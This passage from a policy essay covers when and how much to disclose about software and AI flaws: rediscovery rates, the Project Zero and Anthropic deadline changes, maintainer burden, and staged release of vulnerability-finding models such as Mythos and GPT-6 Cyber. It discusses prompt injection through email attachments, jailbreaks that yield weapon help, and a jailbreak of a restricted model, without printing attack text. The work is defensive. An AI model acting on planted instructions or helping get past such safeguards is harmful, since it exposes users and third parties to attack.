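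| 7 days | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| 30 days | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 45 days | 0.7% | 8.2% |
| 60 days | 1.0% | 10.8% |
| 90 days | 1.4% | 15.7% |

A 30-day embargo at the higher rate is nearly four times as risky as a 90-day embargo at the lower rate. To bring the risk back to 1.4 per cent, the finder would have to publish after about eight days.

The lower rate, 5.7 per cent, comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), which studied one group's collection of zero-day vulnerabilities, meaning ones the vendor doesn't yet know about. It is the share that someone else had discovered and made public after a year, according to a copy of the findings in a mailing-list post, Infowarrior's *The Life and Times of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Their Exploits*. Attackers who find a vulnerability usually keep it to themselves, so the true rate of rediscovery was probably higher.

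According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the study suggests that prompt disclosure may bring relatively little benefit if intelligence agencies' experience is similar. The article also cautions that the collection was small and may have been unusual.

AI has probably raised the rate since then. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test in which AI models reviewed old source code containing 21 known bugs, without being told which rule each bug broke. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some models may have remembered bugs from their training data. Of the nine bugs that no model could recall when asked, the three models found none, one and five respectively.

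Limiting access to the strongest models doesn't prevent rediscovery either. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims Mythos has found over ten thousand major security vulnerabilities* mentions an academic paper in which publicly available models, including GPT-5.5, found some of the bugs credited to Claude Mythos Preview.

None of this evidence gives a value for r. The test directed the models to code that contained a bug, whereas an attacker has to decide where to look. The fifteenfold rise in duplicate reports to Google also points to more rediscovery, but part of it may be due to a larger number of reports overall.

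### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes constant risk. It gives 1.4 per cent over 90 days for RAND's collection, but the measured figure is below 1 per cent, according to Lawfare. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017) also warns that the choice of time interval can greatly change the estimate.

Flaws also differ in how easy they are to find. Suppose half of a set of flaws each have a 90 per cent chance of being rediscovered within a year, and the other half each have a 10 per cent chance. Other people will find about 23 per cent of the flaws within 90 days, because they find the easy ones early. If every flaw had the average chance of 50 per cent, they would find about 16 per cent in that time.

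The formula treats all rediscoveries alike, but a rediscovery does little harm if the finder is a researcher who reports the flaw and a great deal if the finder is a criminal. It also leaves out leaks from people who know about the flaw, and the possibility that an attacker found it before the embargo began.

The most important omission is how the vendor responds to the deadline. Even if the chance of someone else finding the flaw is 50 per cent a year, there is an 84 per cent chance that nobody else finds it in 90 days. Publishing it on day 30 without a repair reveals it to everyone, so a short deadline is worthwhile only if it makes vendors repair flaws faster.

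For example, suppose a vendor repairs flaws on day 80 when it has 90 days and on day 28 when it has 30. At 50 per cent a year, the chance that someone else finds a flaw before the repair falls from 14 to 5 per cent. If the vendor misses the shorter deadline for more than about 9 flaws in 100, publication will expose more flaws than the shorter embargo protects. (This counts both kinds of exposure as equally bad. A secret attack may go unnoticed for longer, but publication informs many more attackers.)

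### The deadlines announced in November 2026

On 13 November 2026, Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) announced shorter deadlines for Project Zero. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) did the same for vulnerabilities that Anthropic finds in other organisations' software. A separate policy covers reports that outsiders send to Anthropic about its own products.

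| Rule | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Old deadline | 90 days | 90 days |
| New deadline | 90 days now, 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for everything else |
| Start of the new rules | 13 November 2026 | Reports sent on or after 1 January 2027 |
| Extra time when a repair is close | None (previously up to 14 days) | 14 days on request |
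| Wait between a patch and full details | No separate wait (previously 30 days) | Usually 30 days (previously 45) |
| Flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |

Anthropic will also try to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, instead of 30. It will agree on a different timetable when a fix is hard to install, as in critical infrastructure, or requires a change to a shared technical standard. The new deadlines don't apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed. Some serious vulnerabilities had already passed the old deadline without being published, and Anthropic is giving the people who maintain the affected software another 30 days.

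Anthropic's reason is that the old norms assumed that repairs were slow and rediscovery was unlikely. AI can now help write patches, and the company says it is seeing more rediscovery, though it gives no figure. Silvanovich also argues that attackers with AI can work out a vulnerability from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details after a patch gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic still waits after a patch to publish the details, so that users have time to install it. Waiting probably does little against skilled attackers, but it may slow those who would only copy a published exploit.

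Project Zero's new rule benefits vendors that act early. Under the *90+30 policy* that the rule replaced, Project Zero published a flaw on day 77 if the vendor patched it on day 47, and on day 113 if the vendor patched it on day 83. It would now publish both on day 90, so the first vendor's customers would have 43 days to install the patch and the second vendor's would have seven.

The loss of extensions could matter as much as the shorter deadline. Of 1,927 vulnerabilities reported while extensions were available, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the 14-day extension. Without the extension, about 15 per cent would have been published before a patch, instead of 3 per cent, unless the stricter rule had made vendors work faster.

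The two organisations also disagree about whether severity should affect the deadline. Project Zero ignores it because attackers are no more likely to find a serious flaw than a minor one. But a serious flaw does more harm if attackers find it, so it makes sense for a vendor to repair it first, and Anthropic's shorter deadline encourages this. Publishing a serious flaw before the repair also does more harm, which is a reason to grant an extension when the vendor is nearly finished.

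OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) instead left the timetable for disclosure open by default, reasoning that as AI finds more bugs, and more complex ones, repairs might take longer. OpenAI kept the right to publish when it judged this to be in the public interest. The approach gives maintainers more time, but it resembles the one that Google's researchers abandoned because repairs took so long.

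### The burden on maintainers

A deadline can't speed up maintainers who have more reports than they can read. Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reports to 680 open-source projects by 2 November. Maintainers had patched 629 of these, or about 12 per cent. The share may rise, since some reports were recent. But 3,225 had gone to maintainers without an independent check by a security firm, and Anthropic warns that these may include false alarms.

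Such reports can waste a lot of time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 of them by early November. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who fears that maintainers will burn out and give up. Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had fixed each bug Project Zero reported to them in 2026 in under 30 days, except one that took 31. Her figures show that volunteers can meet the deadline for well-prepared reports, but not that they could handle many more reports from other finders, each with its own deadline.

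Anthropic says it will suggest a patch where it can and agree on a manageable pace before sending many reports to one project. It also offers maintainers free scanning and access to Claude. The agreed pace probably helps volunteers most, because someone still has to check a suggested patch.

Project Zero is phasing in its deadlines because vendors warned that a sudden change would expose users while vendors were still improving their procedures. Vendors also feared having to fix a minor bug with a deadline before a serious bug without one, and said that some companies might stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible.

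The growth in AI-assisted discovery also weakens an older argument for deadlines. Project Zero argued that publishing a handful of unrepaired vulnerabilities hardly helps attackers, partly because turning a report into a working attack takes a lot of effort. AI has reduced that effort, and a finder with thousands of open reports could publish far more than a handful. AI therefore makes it more dangerous to publish without a repair, even as it makes long embargoes riskier. Before enforcing a 30-day limit, finders should limit their reports to the number maintainers can handle.

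### When no complete repair exists

A 30-day deadline suits an ordinary mistake, such as the one that kept attachments from reaching Quayside's filter, but not the weakness in Larch's model. Retraining may never fully remove that weakness, so an embargo that lasted until the repair was complete could mean never disclosing it.

The bookkeeper should instead base the publication date on when the vendors can contain the harm. Once the assistant needs approval to send mail, publishing the general problem is much less risky for the email company's customers. It also helps other companies' customers, whose assistants may lack this protection. If the vendors have done nothing by the deadline, more secrecy is unlikely to help unless they can explain what they would do with the time.

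If a vendor says it will not issue a patch, Project Zero treats the report as an ordinary bug and publishes the details. A company that dismisses jailbreak reports as expected behaviour likewise has a weak claim to keeping them secret. But its refusal to fix the flaw doesn't justify publishing a prompt that yields instructions for a weapon, because the likely victims had no say in the company's decision.

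The way a repair reaches users should also affect the date. After a vendor repairs an online service, there is little reason to wait another 30 days, because users have nothing to install. Some users of an open-weight model will never switch to the repaired version, so no embargo can last long enough to protect them.

### How much to publish

The date matters less if the finder can publish a warning without the attack. The bookkeeper could first announce only the class of flaw, which is that instructions hidden in attachments can make some email assistants send mail to strangers. Customers could then switch off automatic sending, and other vendors could check their products. Attackers would also learn where to look, and AI tools may help them find a version that works. Publishing the class is safest when it is already widely known, as prompt injection is.

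Buyers would learn more from aggregate results. The researcher could publish the attack's success rates before and after the repair and name the vendors that had acted. This keeps pressure on vendors without revealing the planted text, but it also shows criminals which product is easiest to attack. She could reduce that risk by publishing only combined figures until the slower vendors have had a fair chance to respond.

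A working example of a flaw helps engineers most, because they can test their own products with it and check a vendor's claim to have fixed the flaw. Project Zero publishes demonstration code for this reason and argues that attackers usually need to do much more work before they can use it. That argument is much weaker for a jailbreak or a planted instruction, because the working example is text that anyone may be able to copy and use. The bookkeeper can send the example to vendors and trusted testers and leave it out of her public account.

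Outsiders can't check a claim without seeing the evidence. Anthropic's ledger partly addresses this problem. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the finding's details. Nobody can practically recover the details from the code, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that nothing has changed. The bookkeeper could publish a hash of her full report, which would later show that she hadn't altered the report, but not that the attack had worked.

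She can also announce that a flaw exists before she describes it. Project Zero introduced a trial of this in July 2025 (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, it would name the vendor and the product and give the date of the report and the deadline. This puts pressure on the vendor without revealing a technique. It is riskier for a narrow AI product, because naming an email assistant, for example, may already suggest which attacks to try.

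### One date for several vendors

When a flaw affects several vendors, they need a shared publication date, because the first to publish a repair may reveal the flaw in the others' products. But each additional vendor that receives the report could leak it. If eight vendors each have a 2 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 15 per cent. Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports with third parties because it has seen such sharing increase the risk of leaks and slow patches.

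The team extended the deadline to 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of processors from several manufacturers. This was one of only ten extensions among 2,103 cases. The long embargo gave companies time to prepare difficult repairs, but outsiders noticed the unusual changes to operating systems and began to guess the cause. This helped to end the embargo early, and the finders published on 3 January 2018, six days before the agreed date. Finders should therefore have a public warning ready well before the agreed date.

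The 2025 jailbreak notice from CERT/CC shows a different problem with shared dates. X had about a month less warning than most of the other developers. Counting from the day the last vendor is notified would be fairer, but a finder who keeps discovering more affected vendors could then postpone publication indefinitely. One solution is to count from the last notification but set an outer limit, such as 90 days from the first.

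Anthropic's policy on the flaws it finds in other organisations' software, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, has a less precise rule for weaknesses that affect many projects. The company aims to notify the affected parties and give every maintainer the support needed to respond before it publishes. This is sensible when maintainers can act, but if a weakness affects every language model, some vendors will never be ready, so the finder still needs a final date for publishing.

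### Automatic publication after a repair

Vendors can also commit to publishing the reports they receive, as Google has for those that earn $10,000 or more. Google has to wait 30 days after a repair and at least seven days after telling the finder of the reward. Finders can stay anonymous and propose edits. The commitment excludes special events and grants that may involve unreleased products. Google's programmes for its Chrome browser and ChromeOS publish all reported vulnerabilities after a delay.

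This is far more open than the usual practice among AI developers. Longpre and colleagues found that developers seem to share few reports even with one another. An automatic rule would make it harder for a company to publish only the reports that make it look good.

AI developers would have to change Google's rule before adopting it, because the waiting period starts when a flaw is repaired, and a flaw that nobody can fully repair might never qualify. The $10,000 minimum reward would also exclude every report to OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty if the top reward there is $7,500, as SecurityWeek reported. A developer could instead publish a summary of each report 90 days after accepting it, whether or not the flaw has been repaired, and leave out the working prompt.

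### Choosing a date for four kinds of flaw

The deadlines below are suggestions for the bookkeeper and other finders, not an established standard. If attackers are already using a flaw, the finder should move to a deadline of about seven days and publish enough information for people to protect themselves.

| Kind of flaw | When to publish | What to publish | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary software fault around a model, such as attachments that never reach the filter | After the repair, or after 30 to 45 days if there is none | A warning and the repair first, then full details once customers have had time to install it | The vendor can finish the repair, and a deadline gives it a reason to hurry |
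| A prompt injection that works on several vendors' models | Once the main vendors have limited the harm, or 45 days after the last was told, and no later than 90 days after the first | The class of flaw, success rates and safeguards, without the planted text | Waiting for a complete repair could take forever, and the text may still work elsewhere |
| A jailbreak that produces dangerous knowledge, such as help with a weapon | After vendors have had about 30 days to respond, with earlier private warnings to governments if the danger is severe | That the jailbreak existed, how many models it affected and which vendors responded, but never the prompt or its output | The harm falls on outsiders, and a copied prompt needs little further work |
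| A bias that needs no attacker, such as the unfair ranking of emails | After about 30 days, once the company has had time to check the figures | The full method and results, with personal data removed | Secrecy protects nobody from an attacker, and the people affected are already losing out |

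## Deciding whether to release a dangerous capability

The bookkeeper has to decide when to publish a flaw in other companies' products, whereas AI developers sometimes have to decide whether to release a model or method of their own that works as intended but could help criminals. Suppose Larch, which normally lets anyone download its models, learns that its next one is extremely good at finding software vulnerabilities. This ability is not a flaw that Larch could report to a vendor to fix.

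Developers often discuss such decisions in the language of vulnerability disclosure, but a capable model can stay useful to attackers for longer than a bug report. Once engineers have fixed the bug, the report is of little use against anyone who has installed the patch. The model remains useful against one target after another, and its potential victims may number in the millions and have no patch to install. Withholding the model therefore helps only if somebody uses the time to prepare, or if attackers would not soon get something similar elsewhere.

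### GPT-2 and the argument over openness

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a family of language models, but did not immediately share the parameters of the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake product reviews, comments and news. OpenAI planned to release the models in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using the older name for coordinated disclosure. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how OpenAI's critics then borrowed ideas from computer security too.

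Two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, built and published their own version of GPT-2. They wanted to show that a malicious person could easily do the same, which would make OpenAI's partial release futile. Gokaslan also objected that people who find software vulnerabilities often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

The replication showed that OpenAI could not keep the capability from people with the students' skills and resources. But many spammers had neither, and the published copy spared them the work of building their own. The comparison of delays is less convincing, because a month is often long enough to patch a program, but nobody was preparing a similar fix for fake reviews.

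A team at the University of Washington built a model called Grover to write fake news, so that defenders could study what an attacker might do. The team published the code but at first gave the larger models' parameters only to researchers who asked by email. Several months later it released them to everyone. The team argued that attackers could easily build such a model anyway, that defenders need to understand an attack to prepare for it, and that secrecy is poor protection. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, had at first criticised OpenAI's delay, saying such models weren't dangerous. When his team published one, he accepted that there were dangers but said they were a reason for more openness.

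Grover's results complicate the case for openness. When the team used its detector of machine-written articles to discard those that looked artificial, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of these new examples. A forger with a copy of the detector could filter articles in the same way, so publishing a defence can also help attackers.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

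Shevlane and Dafoe propose comparing how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. They first consider what attackers would know without it, because publication adds little danger if attackers could discover the same thing themselves or learn it from one another.

Some argue that researchers deciding whether to publish a dangerous result should disregard the possibility that another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group used that excuse, all of them would publish and none would feel responsible. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good rule for setting norms, but a developer still needs to estimate when rivals will catch up, because withholding a capability delays its spread until then at most.

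The next factor is attackers' ability to use the knowledge. Some attackers never read research, and others lack the money or skill to apply it. The people who gain most can use a discovery but couldn't have made it themselves, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A published scientific insight is most useful to experts who had nearly reached it, code helps less skilled people, and trained parameters help those who can't afford the computing power for training. A developer can therefore publish some of these and withhold others.

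For defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe ask the same two questions and three more: how many more people will work on a solution because of the publication, whether anyone can find an effective one, and how hard it would be to get it to everyone who needs it.

Whether a fix exists and how hard it is to deploy can decide whether to publish a weakness, as they did for one in mechanical locks that the researcher Matt Blaze published in 2003. In buildings where one master key opens every door, a person with an ordinary key could work out the master key. Blaze saw no simple and fully effective remedy except to give up master keys, and owners would have had to change their locks building by building. Publishing such a finding was normal in computer security, Blaze's field, but locksmiths called him irresponsible.

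The case for openness is much stronger in software. A vendor can often write a complete patch within weeks and distribute it automatically, and attackers might well have found the bug anyway. But many misuses of AI exploit social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People can't stop recognising one another by voice, and software to detect fakes might have to monitor private calls and would sometimes flag real speakers as fake. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication harms security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than it does in computer security.

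The argument is persuasive for voice cloning, but it rests on selected examples rather than measurements of harm. It also covers only deliberate misuse and sets aside the wider benefits of open science, so a negative answer alone does not justify withholding research. The conclusion also depends on what the AI system does. For example, a model that finds bugs threatens software, which people can patch.

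### A bug, a text generator and a bug-finding model

The table applies the five factors to the details of one software bug, a text generator like GPT-2 in 2019, and a model that finds software vulnerabilities.

| Factor | Software bug | Text generator | Vulnerability-finding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What attackers would have anyway | Often the same bug | Skilled groups could build a similar model, but most fraudsters could not | Weaker models now, and probably comparable ones within months |
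| Attackers' ability to use it | High if someone publishes a working exploit | High once someone builds a simple tool | Rising, because the model does much of the skilled work |
| Defenders' resources | The vendor's engineers | Online platforms and researchers who study detection | Software companies, and volunteers who are often overloaded |
| Whether a solution exists | Usually a complete patch | Only partial ones, such as detection and public wariness | A patch for most individual bugs |
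| Cost of spreading it | Low for online services, high for some devices | High, because people must change how they judge what they read | Often low for each bug, but there are thousands |
| Likely effect of immediate openness | Good once a patch is ready | Doubtful | Dangerous until defenders have repaired the worst bugs |

Who gets access first matters most for the vulnerability-finding model. If defenders use it first and fix the bugs it finds, an attacker who gets the same model later will find fewer. A head start would have helped much less with GPT-2, because giving newspapers early access would not have reduced the number of fake stories that others could generate later.

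This reasoning fails when defenders can't patch quickly. OpenAI worked with Dragos, an industrial security company, to test its cybersecurity models in a laboratory. On a mock power plant, a model found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in engineering software that manages data for protective equipment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Power plant operators may need far longer to install a patch than a browser company does, so a head start long enough for browsers may be too short for them.

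### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would use them carelessly, and wanted defenders to benefit first.

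Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access to the model. Partners could use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

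By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. In an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Claude model. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated high or critical. About 91 per cent were real vulnerabilities, and 62 per cent deserved the high or critical rating.

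Repairs lagged behind, as they still did in November. Open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported to them, though Anthropic may have missed some patches. Several maintainers had asked it to slow down. Companies that repaired their own code moved faster. In three weeks, business customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. The two groups' bugs may have differed in difficulty, but the contrast suggests that early access helps most when it goes to organisations whose engineers can make the repairs.

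Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic (2026) wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools. It could not yet offer general access because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had strong enough safeguards.

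### Access by tiers

By autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI had both moved from inviting partners to offering tiers of access that people could apply for. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page describes its tiers. Shivam's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* describes the rules of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders.

| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work | Checks |
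|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Proof of identity and a description of the work |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Evidence of past work or a security programme, and background checks on users |
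| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | In-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work with general-purpose models | Identity checks, monitoring and legal declarations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | Authorised vulnerability research and security testing with specialised models | The same kinds of check |

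OpenAI tested how often its models completed requests for advanced work, such as exploiting several vulnerabilities in sequence. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent with its normal safeguards and only 2 per cent through the Daybreak Blue tier. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through the Daybreak Red tier, completed 95 per cent. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue as Sol without its system-level guardrails, so the model's own training probably accounted for most of Sol's refusals.

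OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised version of GPT-6 Astra, on 5 November. It rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity and first offered it only to selected Daybreak Red customers, with plans to include the rest. OpenAI's researchers had already used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox, even though Mozilla had hardened the browser with several earlier AI models. Giving defenders a head start with one model therefore doesn't let them fix everything its successor can find.

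The same month, OpenAI described a ten-day project in which its agents searched Linux, the operating system core behind Android phones and much of the internet. The agents produced working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities that could give an ordinary user full control of a machine. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) puts the cost at about $1.2 million, or $1,280 per vulnerability. A criminal group with access to the same model could easily afford a few of these exploits.

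Accounts of the repairs conflict. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing the news site CyberScoop, says that the owners had patched all the vulnerabilities in Firefox, Linux and the compression program Brotli. But when the Linux project ended, only 61 of the 948 Linux vulnerabilities had a patch in the main version, another 43 had patches in preparation, and people were reporting and discussing 299 in public. OpenAI had sent hundreds of reports by early November, so maintainers had probably not repaired all 948 yet. The public discussions also mean that restricting the model did not keep every unrepaired bug secret.

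### Who gets in

A developer that restricts access to a model decides which defenders to help, and its first choices may favour large companies that are already well protected. Anthropic replies that it chose organisations whose software many others depend on. The June group came from more than 15 countries, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) repeats a report that NATO and the EU's agency ENISA received access. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised "democratized access" for thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams.

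Wider access brings in more people who might misuse the model. If one applicant in 1,000 has bad intentions and the checks only confirm identity, a group of 50 will probably include no bad actors, while a group of 10,000 will include about ten. The checks can be light. In Fernholz's *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Max Justicz, a technology executive who looks for vulnerabilities as a hobby, says he joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photograph of his driving licence.

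The models run on the developers' servers, so staff can monitor approved users and close their accounts. This makes ten malicious users far less dangerous than a public download. But monitoring won't catch everyone, and an outsider might steal an approved account. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* mentions an investigation into reported unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through another company's systems, but gives little detail.

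Governments can also cut off access. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released to the public with safeguards against hacking. To comply, the company switched both models off for all customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that the government had shown the company evidence of only a narrow jailbreak, which had been used to find a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

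If Anthropic described the evidence correctly, this is a strong objection, because Shevlane and Dafoe's first factor is what attackers would have anyway. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in restoring access, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that Anthropic was widening access to the model again by late August. The episode shows that a hosted model can be withdrawn, which helps in an emergency but is a risk for defenders who have come to rely on it.

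Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run large security projects of this kind. Such a body could also choose the participants and hear appeals from those a developer had turned away.

### Defenders who are left out

Most software companies and volunteers will not be among the first users. They still benefit when an early user repairs software they share, if they install the patches before attackers study them. But the early users won't repair the email company's own code.

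Approved defenders also complain about limits. Justicz used Daybreak Blue to find a severe vulnerability in Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, in about two hours, but he believes OpenAI later made the service less useful for such work. Other security professionals told Fernholz that restrictions hold them back while attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

The developers reply that weaker public models can already find many vulnerabilities, and they have offered credits to help defenders use their tools. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page advertises $1 billion in credits, and Anthropic created a $35 million credit fund for open-source developers in August. Credits don't pay for volunteers' time, so small teams need help fixing vulnerabilities as well as access to the tools.

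### Whether the head start is long enough

A restricted release protects people only until attackers obtain a comparable model. Wendi Whitmore of Palo Alto Networks predicted in April that similar abilities would leak or appear in open models within weeks, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Readies Rollout of New Cyber Model as Industry Shifts to Defense* (2026). Later estimates were that open-weight models lag by about four to seven months, and in June Anthropic predicted that other AI companies would match Mythos Preview within six to 12 months.

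OpenAI took only about a month to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5-Cyber, which an unnamed source in Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) judged roughly equal. Defenders kept their head start because OpenAI also restricted its model. If OpenAI had published the parameters instead, Anthropic's caution would have given defenders only about a month.

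The value of the head start also depends on how fast defenders make repairs. Suppose a model finds 900 serious bugs and maintainers can repair 100 a month. A six-month head start would leave 300 unrepaired. To fix those too, the developer could try to delay attackers for another three months, which may be beyond its control, or pay for enough help to raise the repair rate to 150 a month from the start. In practice the model will keep finding new bugs, which makes the repair rate even more important.

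The available evidence doesn't show whether restricted release has made people safer. In November Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". But ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities* cites Google figures showing that monthly vulnerability disclosures had more than doubled since January, and that the number of vulnerabilities under attack had followed a similar trend. Attacks might have increased faster if the developers had released their models to everyone, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

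There is still a strong case for restricting access at first, because the early users repaired many real vulnerabilities and a developer can widen access later. That case weakens as attackers catch up, and a developer should plan for this from the beginning.

### A procedure for Larch

Larch could make its decision in seven steps, before it publishes anything about the model.

1. **Describe the misuse.** Larch should state who might use the model, against whom and with what result. It should also consider likely improvements. Critics of OpenAI's caution argued that GPT-2's text was too hard to direct to be useful for propaganda, but later models soon began to overcome that weakness.
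2. **Measure what the release would add.** If Larch's model finds 65 of 100 test vulnerabilities and the best model available for download finds 60, withholding it protects few people. If the other model finds only ten, withholding it could matter a great deal.
3. **Find out who can repair the damage, and how fast.** Larch should ask maintainers how many reports they can handle each month. If no defence exists, as with a method for making a virus that has no vaccine or treatment, early access won't create one, and Larch should keep the dangerous part private.
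4. **Divide the release into parts.** Larch can separately consider its general findings, the training method, the code, access through its own servers and the parameters.
5. **Choose the first users by the repairs they can make.** These should include maintainers of widely shared software and operators of equipment that takes a long time to patch. Larch should publish its criteria and let an outsider review refusals.
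6. **Begin with the access that is easiest to withdraw.** A few organisations would use the model on Larch's servers, followed by a larger group of verified defenders and then the public, with safeguards. The parameters would come last, if at all.
7. **Set review dates and name the person who can halt the release.** Larch should decide in advance which evidence would lead it to widen or narrow access.

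| New evidence | What Larch should do |
|---|---|
| Maintainers have repaired most of the serious findings | Admit the next group of defenders |
| Unrepaired reports are piling up | Slow the reports and pay for help with repairs before searching for more bugs |
| Outside testers with plenty of time fail to defeat the public version's safeguards | Offer that version to everyone through Larch's servers |
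| Someone finds a jailbreak that unlocks much more than other public models offer | Restrict the public version until the safeguards improve |
| An approved user attacks a system without permission | Close the account, warn the victim and check whether similar users could do the same |
| A downloadable model from another developer matches Larch's on the same tests | Give the remaining defenders access quickly, since waiting now protects them very little |

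The last result would also weaken the case for withholding the parameters, but Larch should first check that the other model is as cheap and easy to use. If finding the same bugs with that model costs 50 times as much, many criminals couldn't afford it, and releasing Larch's parameters would permanently remove that obstacle.
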